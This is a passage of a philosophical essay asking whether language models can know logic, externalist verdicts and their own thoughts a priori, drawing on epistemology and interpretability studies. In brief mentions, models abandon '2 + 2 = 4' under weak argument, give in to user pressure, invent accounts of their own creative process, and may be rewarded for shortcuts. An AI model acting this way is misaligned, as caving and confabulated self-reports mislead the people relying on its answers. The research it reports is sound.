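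Schechter, in *The Theoretical Significance of the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction*, offers a test that is easier to apply. He agrees with Williamson that Norman forms his two beliefs in nearly the same way, but thinks different evidence would undermine them. Suppose Norman gets strong but misleading evidence that he only dreamed the lessons in which he learned the word "crimson". He may no longer know how other people use the word, but he still knows that all crimson things are red. If he finds out instead that he dreamed the lessons about *Who's Who*, he no longer has any reason to think the books are red.

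A similar test for a network would be to give it strong evidence that somebody had made up the documents about France in its training text. It should then stop trusting its belief about Paris. It would have no reason to doubt a sum it could work out on the spot, or its judgment that it is now thinking that water is wet. (The test concerns what a model ought to do. The models that Sokol and colleagues argued with gave up 2 + 2 = 4 on much weaker grounds.)

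The test fails if the evidence discredits *all* of the training text. Norman's dream affected only a few words, and he could still think clearly about what it meant. A network learns to reason from the same text that teaches it geography, so evidence against the whole text would also be evidence against the reasoning it needs to assess that evidence. Schechter offers the test only as a rough guide, because evidence can undermine a belief without discrediting the experience behind it.

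### Proof and experiment

Boghossian (2020), in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, denies that Norman could learn the colour of *Who's Who* by imagining one volume. In his example, Norman remembers that the taxis in London were all the same dark colour, but not which colour. He could hardly find out by picturing a taxi. Similarly, to generalise from one imagined book, Norman would need reason to believe that the volumes share a colour and that he has pictured the right colour. He could get that reason only from experience, whereas the corresponding assumptions about shades of crimson would normally be a priori. Boghossian suspects that if Norman does know the books' colour, he is remembering what they look like, even if he can't recall seeing any particular one.

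Williamson asks in return how anyone could know those assumptions about crimson. Boghossian answers that he can reject the comparison without explaining this.

Boghossian concedes that if a belief is justified whenever it comes from a reliable process, then experience often does have the intermediate role that Williamson describes, since it makes people's abilities more reliable. But he rejects this theory of justification, partly because of Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp, who has accurate beliefs about the temperature because of a device in his head that he knows nothing about. Boghossian thinks that such beliefs are not justified.

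A network can resemble Mr Truetemp, because engineers have given it reliable habits and it may have no reasons it could examine for many of its answers. Someone who agrees with Boghossian may have to deny that those answers are knowledge of any kind. Anyone who thinks reliability is enough can credit the network with knowledge, but then has to accept Williamson's intermediate role. Boghossian's reply therefore defends the distinction better for people than for networks.

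Melis and Wright, in *Williamsonian Scepticism about the A Priori*, also think the problem is generalising from one case, and they replace crimson with a clearer example. Norman imagines a square, rotates it 45 degrees, sees a diamond and concludes that all squares are diamonds. Like the conclusion about *Who's Who*, this is reasonable only if the case he imagined is typical. Melis and Wright distinguish two kinds of background condition. A *lemma* is a condition that a thinker needs independent assurance of before she draws the conclusion. A *prop* must be true and she must not doubt it, but she doesn't need to check it first.

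The claim that the volumes share a colour is a lemma. Norman would need some reason to think the others matched if he were holding a real volume, and it is hard to see why he should need less when he only imagines one. The claim that the square is typical is either a prop or something he can settle just by thinking about squares. Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, adds that anyone who felt the need to test more squares cut out of paper would look idiotic. Turning the square is a tiny proof, which cannot lead to a false conclusion if Norman does it correctly. Picturing the book is more like an experiment, because whether it gives the right answer depends on what the publishers happened to do.

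Schechter objects that some pairs of examples involve no generalisation. Norman might judge only that the crimson thing he is imagining is red, or that some red thing is a volume of *Who's Who*. Lemmas about what is typical would not distinguish these two judgements, though the contrast between proof and experiment still might.

That contrast is useful for networks because it doesn't depend on whether they are conscious or on what they remember of their training. Asked for 487 + 256, a model might add the columns and carry the ones, which gives 743 if it makes no mistake. Or it might produce a number like those that usually follow such questions, which will be right only if its training text was helpful. Reports about its own thoughts can differ in the same way. If a model really makes Burge's judgment when it writes "I am thinking that water is wet", the judgment cannot be false. But it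 might write the same sentence after inferring from a conversation about rain that it is probably thinking about water, which is closer to an experiment.

### Corrupted reasoning and observed brains

John Hawthorne also thinks philosophers have overrated the distinction, and he argues for this partly with his imagined gas that corrupts reasoning. He assumes that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning roughly that the knower could not easily have gone wrong using the same method. So a logician with the gas drifting around her doesn't know her conclusion, however well she reasons, while her exact double in clean air does. Knowledge gained by pure thought would then depend on the surroundings, just as perceptual knowledge does.

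Melis and Wright reply that this will persuade only people who already accept such a theory of knowledge. They think that working out a sum with one's eyes closed is one of the best examples of the opposite, a belief justified by thinking that a person can examine for herself. The reply is weaker for networks, because it is doubtful how well they can examine their own thinking. Researchers could, however, estimate safety by putting the same question to a model in a thousand different prompts, some deliberately misleading, and counting the mistakes. The result would depend on which prompts they thought the model could easily have received.

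Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, offers a more physical argument in *A Priori*, on the website Read the Sequences. He argues that thoughts are events in brains, so a scientist could in principle learn that 1 + 1 = 2 by watching the events in someone else's brain as that person works it out. Yudkowsky sees no difference between this and working it out oneself, which he describes as "observing your own brain as evidence". He also complains that calling a belief a priori does not explain why the brain gets it right.

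The complaint is fair, but the scientist and the person doing the sum are in different positions. The scientist needs some reason to think that the brain she is watching is good at arithmetic before she can conclude that 1 + 1 = 2. Otherwise she has learned only that it produced the answer 2. The brain's reliability is therefore what Melis and Wright call a lemma for her. It is only a prop for the person doing the sum, who doesn't first have to establish that he can add.

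Engineers can actually make this observation of a network. They can record every number it computes, and they might use the recording to find out what it is thinking. If Yudkowsky is right, the network's knowledge of its own thoughts does not differ in kind from the engineers' knowledge of them. However, the engineers would need a theory of what the numbers represent, whereas the network can make Burge's judgment without one.

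### Reliability and source

If Williamson is right, "Is the model's self-knowledge a priori?" is a poor question. It would be better to ask what the model's report depends on, how reliable it is and when it would be wrong. Someone who knew that a report came from the model's present state and was nearly always correct, but that a misleading prompt could make it wrong, would learn little more by being told that it was a priori.

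The disagreement over how to classify introspection supports his view. By McKinsey's wide definition, Oscar knows a priori that he is thinking that water is wet. Boghossian counts introspection, like the senses, as a source of empirical justification, so by his definition Oscar knows it empirically. Reclassifying introspection changes nothing about Oscar or about a model.

But the replies to Williamson show that asking about reliability alone would be a mistake. One model might report its thoughts correctly 99 times out of 100 by guessing from the conversation, and another might do equally well by drawing on its own states. Their reports would have different sources of warrant, and different things would undermine that warrant. Asking about the source recovers much of what philosophers wanted from the old distinction, though it allows more than two answers. Schechter thinks the old term is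 still useful for picking out puzzling cases, where knowledge does not seem to work like perception. He compares it to the word "salad", which is useful for ordering lunch even though it marks no deep division among foods.

Williamson also argues that if the distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge is shallow, this undermines McKinsey's argument and any other that relies on the absurdity of knowing a priori about the external world. This inference seems hasty. If Oscar seriously wondered whether water existed, it would be odd if he could settle the matter by noticing what he was thinking, whatever we called the resulting knowledge. We could also still ask where he got his warrant for believing that water exists.

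## Logic and externalism learned from other people's writing

If a language model is asked whether "the street is wet" follows from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet", it will answer yes. If it is asked what Twin Oscar's word "water" refers to, it will probably answer XYZ. Both answers are in books, and the model's training text very likely included some of those books. The model might believe both answers on the authority of whoever wrote the books, as most people believe that Neptune is colder than Mars. Or it might be able to work the answers out, in which case it learned only the method from the books.

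The difference matters to anyone who thinks training can play a merely enabling role. If a model accepts logic and externalism only on authority, its training seems to have supplied the evidence for them as well as the concepts. Burge, however, once argued that someone can know something a priori just by being told it.

### Taking someone's word for a theorem

Burge made this claim in "Content Preservation" (1993). Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains it with an example. Sally has proved that 65,537 is a prime number, and she tells Rick, who hasn't. Rick is a competent speaker, so he is entitled to rely on his apparent understanding that somebody has asserted this. He is also entitled to accept what he has understood unless he has reason to doubt it. Burge thought that neither entitlement got its force from perception, so if Sally's knowledge is a priori, Rick's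 is too. If she tells him instead that housecats are smaller than koalas, his entitlements are the same, but his knowledge is empirical because hers is.

Rick has to hear Sally, but Burge regarded the hearing as a trigger, like looking at a diagram while thinking about geometry. He also compared it to memory, which keeps the earlier steps of a long deduction available but is not one of the premises. He limited the claim to sentences that a listener can understand just by knowing the language. "That is brand new" doesn't qualify, because the listener has to look at what the speaker is pointing to.

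In 1998 Burge extended the idea to computers. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and used a computer to check them because people would have taken far too long. Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem only empirically, since they had to assume that such programs were reliable. Burge thought instead that the computer had carried out the mathematicians' own reasoning, so they could rely on its output as they relied on their memories, without first testing whether it was reliable.

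If Burge was right, a model might know some logic a priori even if it merely accepted what logicians wrote. It might also know externalism a priori, provided that Putnam did. But philosophers disagree about externalism far more than about prime numbers. Burge's entitlement to believe what one is told lasts only while one has no reason for doubt, and a model trained on Putnam and Burge has also been trained on their critics, who may give it such a reason.

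Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, describes a case in which Professor X tells her a theorem he has just proved, but Professor Y tells her that X is highly unreliable. Later she catches Y spreading lies about X. She can trust X again, but only because of what she has learned empirically about Y, so even on Burge's view she doesn't know the theorem a priori. Similarly, a model that discounted Putnam's critics because most philosophers side with him would be relying on an empirical fact about philosophers.

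### What "John told me" contributes

Malmgren rejects Burge's view even for listeners who have no reason for doubt. Suppose John tells her that it is raining. If someone asks what justifies her belief, part of her answer is that John said so. If he instead shows her a proof of a theorem and she works through it, she can justify her belief by giving the steps of the proof and needn't mention him. John's word is therefore part of her reason for believing that it is raining, but not for believing the theorem. She can know what John said only by perceiving it, so she knows empirically whatever she learns by testimony, even a theorem she accepts on someone's word.

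To avoid this conclusion, Burge would have to hold that her belief about what John said causes her belief about the rain without being a reason for it. Malmgren thinks this would make ordinary testimony like hypnosis. In her example, a man knows there are seven boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that his next belief, whatever it is, will make him believe there are twelve children. His next belief happens to be that there are five girls. He arrives at the right total, but not because he added five and seven.

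Graham thinks Malmgren's argument fails because she assumes that a listener first learns that a particular person has said something and then infers that someone has. According to Graham, Burge can say that these are separate pieces of knowledge. Rick learns through perception that the speaker is Sally, and through his grasp of the language that somebody has asserted that 65,537 is prime.

But Burge gave up the view by 2011. He came to think that people can't reliably understand what others say unless they reliably perceive the words, so perception contributes to the warrant. He calls this warrant "barely empirical". Proofs are different, because even a misread diagram may prompt a reader to think of a good proof, and his warrant comes from understanding that proof. Burge's new view presumably applies to computer printouts too, at least when someone has to read the result and take it on trust.

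Burge once imagined creatures whose assertions pass straight from one mind into another's understanding, without sounds or marks. He still allows that such creatures could know a priori what others had asserted, but no longer thinks this shows anything about people. A language model is more like an ordinary reader than like one of these creatures. It has no eyes or ears, and text reaches it as a list of numbers, but the numbers stand for pieces of words, not thoughts. The model has to distinguish one token from another and get from the tokens to what the writer meant, much as a person does with printed letters. So if taking in text counts as experience, the model's understanding of Putnam is, like a person's, barely empirical.

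It isn't even clear that the model takes anyone's word for anything in pretraining. Gradient descent starts adjusting the weights long before the network can understand a sentence, let alone recognise it as somebody's assertion. Malmgren considers very young children who may pick up beliefs from speech before they have any concept of saying something. She allows that those beliefs may be warranted, but she is reluctant to call them knowledge and sees no reason to think they are a priori.

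Authority therefore looks like a poor source of a priori knowledge for a model. If the model knows logic or externalism a priori, it must be able to see for itself that they are right.

### Why nobody can take all of logic on trust

Suppose that a model accepts the inference about the wet street only because logicians endorse modus ponens. To apply their endorsement, it would have to reason as follows:

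1. If an argument has the form of modus ponens, its conclusion follows.
2. This argument has that form.
3. So its conclusion follows.

This step is another instance of modus ponens. If the model had to rely on logicians' testimony for it too, it would need a further argument of the same form, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll illustrated this in 1895 with a story about a tortoise who accepts every premise Achilles offers him, including premises about what follows from what, but never draws the conclusion. Anyone who infers anything must make some inferences without first consulting a rule, and so must a model, if it infers at all.

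Williamson suggests that people may learn to recognise modus ponens in the course of learning words such as "if". If so, there may be no time when a learner fully understands "if" but still needs an expert to tell her that modus ponens is valid. A network also learns to use "if" and to continue arguments containing it from the same text. Nobody has to accept externalism in order to think, however, so a model could have taken the whole doctrine from Putnam without being able to work out any of it alone.

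In *A Naturalistic A Priori* (1998), the philosopher Georges Rey imagined a mind with a built-in system of deduction. The system can prove some things without premises. For example, it can suppose that *p and q* is true, infer *p*, then drop the supposition and conclude that *if p and q, then p*. A thinker with this system would come to believe the result whatever her surroundings were like, and the result would always be true. Rey thinks such a reliable process could give her a priori knowledge of logic without a mysterious faculty of insight.

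An untrained network has no such system, but training might build one. If it did, the system would work exactly as Rey's does. The network could use it without consulting its training text, and the text would not be a premise because the system would use no premises.

The explanation of why the rules are good ones would differ. Schechter points out in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* that people's beliefs about logic mostly match the facts, and that it is hard to say why. The more immediate explanation of a network's reliability is that the people who wrote its training text mostly reasoned well, though why they did is Schechter's question again. If everyone had habitually inferred rain from a wet street, training might have built in that fallacy instead. But a student's logic depends on her teachers in the same way, and that doesn't make it testimony.

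Rey's mind is useful because it separates having a rule from having been told about one. It doesn't show which is true of a real network, so researchers have to find out by looking at how networks reach their answers.

### Which documents affect an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues (2024) traced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, back to their training text. They took about five million documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens, from the pretraining text and estimated how much each had influenced the models' answers to factual questions and to three kinds of simple mathematical problem, such as finding the slope of a line.

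They could not retrain a large model five million times, leaving out a different document each time. Instead they used an approximation called an *influence function*, which estimates how the probability of an answer would change if training had given a document slightly more weight. In simplified form, the influence of a document d on an answer a is

I(a, d) = g(a) · H⁻¹g(d).

Here g(a) lists how the log-probability of the answer changes as each weight changes, and g(d) does the same for the document. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. Influence is positive if the document would push the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

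For factual questions, the models mostly relied on different documents for each question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer tended to have a similar influence on the answers to other problems of the same kind with different numbers. The most influential documents for these problems usually didn't contain the answer, but many demonstrated a method, using a formula or computer code.

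This is good evidence that the models were not just repeating answers they had read. It also fits the contrast between geography and arithmetic, which would not exist if the argument from origin were right. A model answers "Paris" because people wrote that Paris is the capital, but it finds a slope using a method it learned from people's demonstrations.

But someone can work out an answer with a method she has taken on trust. A schoolgirl who has memorised the quadratic formula can solve a quadratic equation that nobody has solved before. If she has no idea why the formula works, she is relying on her teacher's word, so her knowledge of the solution is partly empirical. Ruis and colleagues' results do not show whether the models were in her position or could also see why their methods worked. An influence score measures a document's causal effect on the probability of an answer, and a document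 that demonstrates a method could have that effect by supplying either a skill or something to be believed.

The three kinds of problem were also much simpler than those that models now solve, and the documents were only a sample of the pretraining text. It would be interesting to repeat the study for a logical inference, with one set of documents that state the rule and another that only use it.

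### Training on brackets and programs

Researchers can also change a network's training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes networks trained first on sequences produced by simple explicit rules, such as strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Different kinds of sequence improved different abilities when the networks went on to other tasks. The researchers also looked for the parts of the networks that held the useful results of this first training.

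*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes the same idea on a larger scale, as a short warm-up before ordinary pretraining on language, code or mathematics. The warm-up made the later training more effective, apparently because it taught the networks something they learned less well from ordinary text. The researchers compare the warm-up to infants playing with stacking blocks before they learn to reason about harder things.

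These experiments matter here because nobody asserts anything by writing "(()())", so a network trained on such strings can't inherit an author's warrant for a claim about the world. If it learns from them to track which brackets are still open, it has gained a skill without relying on testimony. That is close to the enabling role that some philosophers hope training can play.

Matching brackets falls far short of knowing that an argument is valid. The skill might help a network follow nested "if" clauses without teaching it anything about what follows from them. The networks also went on to train on ordinary text, so their later abilities came from both kinds of training. These experiments show that training can shape reasoning without teaching facts, but they don't show how much of a modern model's logic came about that way.

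In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues carried out a later stage of training without giving the model any problems or solutions. Instead, the model invented small programming problems and then tried to solve them. In some it had to predict a program's output, in others find an input that would produce a given output, and in others write a program that fit several examples. A computer ran the programs to check the answers, and the results served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The model became better at both programming and mathematics.

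These answers did not rest on any writer's authority. When the model predicted that a program would return 17, it was rewarded because the program did return 17. Tymoczko's argument that running a program is an experiment is less convincing when applied to a model's training than to a mathematician's evidence for the four-colour theorem. It would imply that the model's skill rests on thousands of experimental results, but a child who learns to add by having her sums marked does not later cite the marks as evidence that 5 + 7 = 12.

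There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. The model had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so it started with whatever logic it had learned from people. The reward also depended on the answer and not on the reasoning, so a model could get it through a lucky guess or a shortcut, and training would strengthen the shortcut if it worked often enough.

### Valid arguments with silly conclusions

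If a model really applies a rule of logic, it should do so whatever the argument is about. Consider two arguments:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers.
- All fish can read. Trout are fish. So trout can read.

The first argument is invalid, even though everything in it is true, and replacing roses with cats shows what is wrong. The second is valid but has an absurd conclusion. A thinker who accepts the first and rejects the second is judging them by what she knows about roses and trout.

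People often make this kind of mistake, and so do language models. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to confuse an argument's plausibility with its validity. They reduced the problem by altering the models' internal activity as the models answered, without changing their weights.

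When a model judges an argument by how plausible its conclusion is, its warrant is empirical, because it comes from what the model has learned about flowers. This can be true even when the answer is right. A model that accepts a valid argument because it already believes the conclusion is a little like the hypnotised man who gets the right number of children without adding.

The success of the intervention suggests, though, that the models already had some ability to judge validity and that plausibility was interfering with it. Psychologists find the same interference in students, who can nevertheless follow a proof when they concentrate. The same model may work out one inference and be swayed by the subject matter in the next, so warrant has to be judged one answer at a time.

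A stricter test would use invented words, so that the model couldn't rely on facts about the things named. For example, if every blicket is a dax and no dax is a wug, then no blicket is a wug. A model that does equally well with blickets and with roses is probably relying on the argument's form. But it could have learned to recognise common patterns of argument from logic textbooks, which are full of examples about Xs and Ys. Williamson would answer that human logicians also recognise patterns.

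### Proofs that nobody had written

When a model produces a new proof, it cannot have learned that proof from someone else's writing. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it had learned partly by trying to prove millions of statements and being rewarded when Lean accepted a proof. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and Lean has verified some of those proofs too.

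This rules out the simplest version of the view that models only repeat what they have read. A system that proves a conjecture nobody had settled can't have learned the theorem from someone else. If it knows that the theorem is true, its warrant must come from the proof, the checker or both.

The source of the system's warrant depends on how the system works. A program that wrote down random strings of symbols and sent each one to Lean would find a proof if it ran for long enough, but it would have no insight. Any warrant it had for the theorem would come entirely from Lean accepting the proof. It would be in a worse position than Appel and Haken, who at least understood what their computer was checking.

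Real systems don't work like this, because there are far too many strings. Suppose a proof has forty steps, with only ten moves worth considering at each step. There are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need more than 10²³ years to check them all. A system that finds the proof in a few days must be very good at choosing which moves to try.

Being good at choosing moves is not quite the same as seeing that they are valid. A chess player may feel that a sacrifice is promising but need to calculate whether it works. Similarly, a system could have an excellent sense of which steps lead towards a proof but rely on Lean to check whether they are valid. That sense would explain how it found the proof, but its warrant for believing the theorem would still depend on Lean. A high proportion of valid steps *before* any checking would be better evidence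 that the system can recognize validity itself. If a model without access to Lean writes a long new proof and every step is correct, it is hard to believe that it had no grasp of what followed from what.

Even then, Lean checks only the proof, not the state of the system that produced it, so it would accept the same proof from the coin. Some philosophers who follow Burge draw a related distinction for human users. They think that a mathematician who simply trusts a neural network when it announces a theorem has only inductive evidence for the theorem, because she can't follow what the network is doing. But if she runs the network's proof through a checker whose workings she understands, she can know the theorem a priori, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

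The evidence about logic is fairly encouraging for the view that a model can know some things by working them out. The models that Ruis and colleagues studied drew on methods more than on stored answers, and later systems produce valid proofs that no one had given them. This doesn't show that a model's logic is a priori, since Quine would deny that anyone's is, but it does make it hard to maintain that a model relies merely on other people's authority for its logic.

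### Twin Earth for a model that has not read Putnam

There is much less evidence about externalism. A model that can do logic can follow Putnam's argument from its premises to its conclusion. But one premise, that Twin Oscar's word "water" refers to XYZ and not to H2O, is a verdict about a case, which logic does not supply.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malmgren's standard examples of intuitive judgments, which people make in response to a thought experiment, include verdicts on Twin Earth. When a current model answers "XYZ", it may be making such a judgment, or it may be reporting what philosophers usually say, since it has read the story many times with the answer attached. Changing the details does not help much to show which, because a model that has read enough philosophy will still recognise the story if the liquid becomes a metal and the planet becomes an island.

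A better test would use a model whose training text contained no version of the story. Putnam published his argument in the 1970s, so the text would have to be older than that. The History LLMs project has developed a family of such models called Ranke-4B, with about four billion weights each. It trains them from scratch on dated historical text, with cut-off dates ranging from 1913 to 1946.

The 1913 model would be a good choice. By 1913 chemistry textbooks gave the composition of water, so the model should have learned that water is H2O. Its training data would not mention heavy water, which chemists isolated in the 1930s. Heavy water might affect the model's verdict, because people decided to call it a kind of water.

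An experimenter could tell the model about a traveller who reaches a distant island where the lakes contain a clear, tasteless liquid. The islanders drink it, wash in it and call it "water". The traveller calls it water too. Later a chemist discovers that it contains neither hydrogen nor oxygen. The experimenter could ask the model whether the traveller was right to call it water, and whether the islanders are talking about the same stuff as people in London when they use the word. As Putnam did in one version, the experimenter could then move the story back to 1750, when nobody in either place knew any chemistry. An externalist would say that even then the islanders' word and the Londoners' word referred to different liquids.

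The experiment would need several controls. Some stories should include a hidden composition that makes no difference. For example, if the islanders make umbrellas from an unknown fibre, they are still umbrellas. A model that answers "different" to both kinds of story is probably reacting to the mention of a difference. The experimenter should also vary the wording and repeat each question many times, since a small model may give unstable answers. Plain reasoning problems of similar length would show whether the model can follow the stories at all. Finally, it would help to train a second model on the same historical text plus Putnam's papers, since any difference between the two models' answers would then be due to the papers.

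Suppose the 1913 model agreed with Putnam about the liquids and also gave sensible answers about umbrellas. It could not have taken the verdict on Putnam's authority. That result would make it more plausible that a current model could reach the verdict unaided, though a current model might still be repeating Putnam.

A model could still have learned from the older text how people use words for substances. Writers before 1913 had often discussed fool's gold, which looks like gold but is a different mineral. In 1863 a French mineralogist found that "jade" covered two minerals, and people went on calling both jade. John Locke had distinguished the hidden constitution of gold from the features by which people recognise it.

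The model might use what it had learned in two ways. It might reason that English speakers usually defer to chemists about such words, and so would probably not call the liquid water. The warrant for that prediction would be empirical. Or it might apply its concept of water to the new case, as a person does who has never thought about how others use the word. The passages about gold would then have helped to give it the concept, and there would be some reason to give its verdict the same status as the verdict of a person who reached it in this second way.

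The answers alone might not show whether the model was predicting usage or applying its own concept. The experimenter could tell the model that, according to a reliable survey, most English speakers would call the island's liquid "water". If the model had been predicting usage, this should change its verdict completely. If it had been applying its own concept, it could conclude that other people meant something different by the word. But it might also change its answer because it deferred to other speakers about what its own word meant, as externalists themselves encourage. The survey would therefore provide useful but inconclusive evidence.

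A failure would be harder to interpret. With four billion weights, the model is small by current standards and might fail because it could not follow the story. It might also have learned a different concept of water. If the text of 1913 used "water" mainly for whatever people drank and washed in, calling the island's liquid water could be a correct use of the word as the model had learned it. A failure would suggest that current models get the verdict from Putnam's readers only if the model handled the control problems well and still could not explain why anyone might side with him.

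Modern writing may also contaminate the training data. A book from 1890 may survive in an edition with an introduction from 1990. A model that has only learned to continue old documents is awkward to question, so developers may train it further on example conversations. If a modern model wrote those conversations, they could contain some modern philosophy.

Even if the experiment succeeded completely, a model's answers could match Putnam's about the two liquids in Twin Earth and still conflict with the first premise of Boghossian's version of the reductio, that nobody can think about water unless E is true. The experimenter should therefore also ask a model from 1913 whether people on Dry Earth, who have only ever seen an illusion of water, could wonder if water is wet.

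## Whether a network's self-reports come from the states they describe

A language model can arrive at the sentence "I am thinking that water is wet" in at least four ways, and only some of them would give it knowledge of what it is thinking. Such knowledge is a priori in the wide sense only if the model did not get it by observing itself from outside or by repeating what people write about minds and machines. Nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether the model meets this condition.

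### Four routes to a self-report

The simplest way a self-report can arise without coming from the state it describes is *imitation*. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and a model may produce such a description because it is what a person would probably say next. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model described jotting down words, picturing elephants on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no way of reading anything aloud. They conclude that it was most likely mimicking people's accounts of how they write. Even if such a report happened to be true, it would not be knowledge.

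A self-report can also come from *instruction*, when developers fine-tune a model on statements about itself and the model repeats them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, without inspecting its own design. If the model knows this, its knowledge is empirical, like its knowledge of the name of the company that built it. Developers can't train a model in advance on what it will be thinking when a user asks, but they can train it to give a stock answer, such as that it has no thoughts.

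A model can also use *inference* from its visible output. For example, it might conclude from a conversation about rain that it is probably thinking about water. The conversation is real evidence, but anyone else who reads it has the same evidence, and the model's knowledge is empirical.

Finally, there may be an *internal link*, in which the state that the report describes causes the report from inside the network, without going through any words the model has written. A pattern of activity that represents water would lead the model to write "water", and a different pattern would have led it to write "bicycles". *In-Context Neurofeedback* uses the human example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behaviour. If the link is good enough for knowledge, that knowledge is a priori in the wide sense, which includes introspection. None of the other routes clearly provides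 a priori knowledge in this sense.

The routes can also combine. Fine-tuning could teach a model to use an internal link it already had, in which case the fine-tuning would play only an enabling role.

### Whether people do any better

Some philosophers think that people know their own minds largely by inference. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that we find out about ourselves much as we find out about others, by noticing what we do and say. He thought we know ourselves better mainly because we have more evidence, including what we say silently to ourselves.

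Peter Carruthers, the defender of innate knowledge, developed a related view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He thinks people have a faculty for working out what others are thinking and that they also use it on themselves. It has access to what they see, feel and imagine, and to their inner speech, but not to their judgments and decisions, which it has to infer. People don't notice themselves making these inferences, so their self-knowledge seems direct.

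Part of the evidence is that people invent explanations of their own behaviour without realising it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. This is weaker evidence about the kind of self-knowledge discussed here, because the shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen a pair, not about which pair they preferred.

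If Carruthers is right, a model that interprets its own output is doing much the same thing people do. His view also makes it harder to say which self-knowledge is a priori. A woman who learns that she is angry by hearing herself shout knows it empirically. But if she learns it by interpreting only her inner speech, she has not investigated the external world, so her knowledge seems to be a priori by McKinsey's definition.

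Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which Comșa and Shanahan compare to an inner monologue. A model that reads back its hidden reasoning is somewhat like the woman who interprets her inner speech. However, the reasoning returns to the model through the same input as the user's words, and an engineer could have changed it first. If the model can access its earlier thoughts only by reading them, it seems closer to someone consulting her diary, and its knowledge is empirical.

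### Guessing a temperature setting

Comșa and Shanahan define introspection more loosely than this. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their example uses a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "high".

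The sampling temperature did cause these answers, but only by affecting a sentence that anyone could read. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a patient whose temperature is taken while he sleeps. When he wakes, he can read the thermometer and correctly say that he has a fever without introspecting. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

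They also found that the models were poor at inferring their own temperature. They asked four models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second test, models judged sentences that they or other models had written at clearly low or high temperatures. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own temperature than on another model's.

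Their definition is useful for deciding whether to trust a model's reports, but it doesn't quite match the wide sense of "a priori", because equally reliable reports can have different sources of warrant. A model that passes the test probably isn't relying on public evidence, but one that fails might still have an internal link between its states and its reports.

### Predicting one's own answers

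In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared how well models predicted their own behaviour and each other's. They asked a model questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about a prompt it was not answering. They fine-tuned this model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. If the predictions came only from training data, both models should have predicted the first model's behaviour about equally well.

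On new tasks, Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, was right about Llama only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself in the training. Its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

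Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out what it would answer and then read off the second letter. In the same way, a person can find out that she would say "Paris" if asked for the capital of France. She seems to learn about herself just by thinking, but she learns how she would behave, not what she is thinking now. The models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama (76.5% against 74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's pressure to change its answer.

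Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised another difficulty. Every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself better without having any special access. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them, using pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. For sentences S₁ and S₂, they measured a model's direct preference as

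D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured its answer. If a model could introspect, its answers should match its own values of D better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from different random weights. Once the researchers allowed for similarity, they found no such advantage, either here or in a second experiment on predicting words.

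This is a good control, but the questions gave the models little reason to introspect. "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and most of the models answered it well. People can answer it without considering their own minds.

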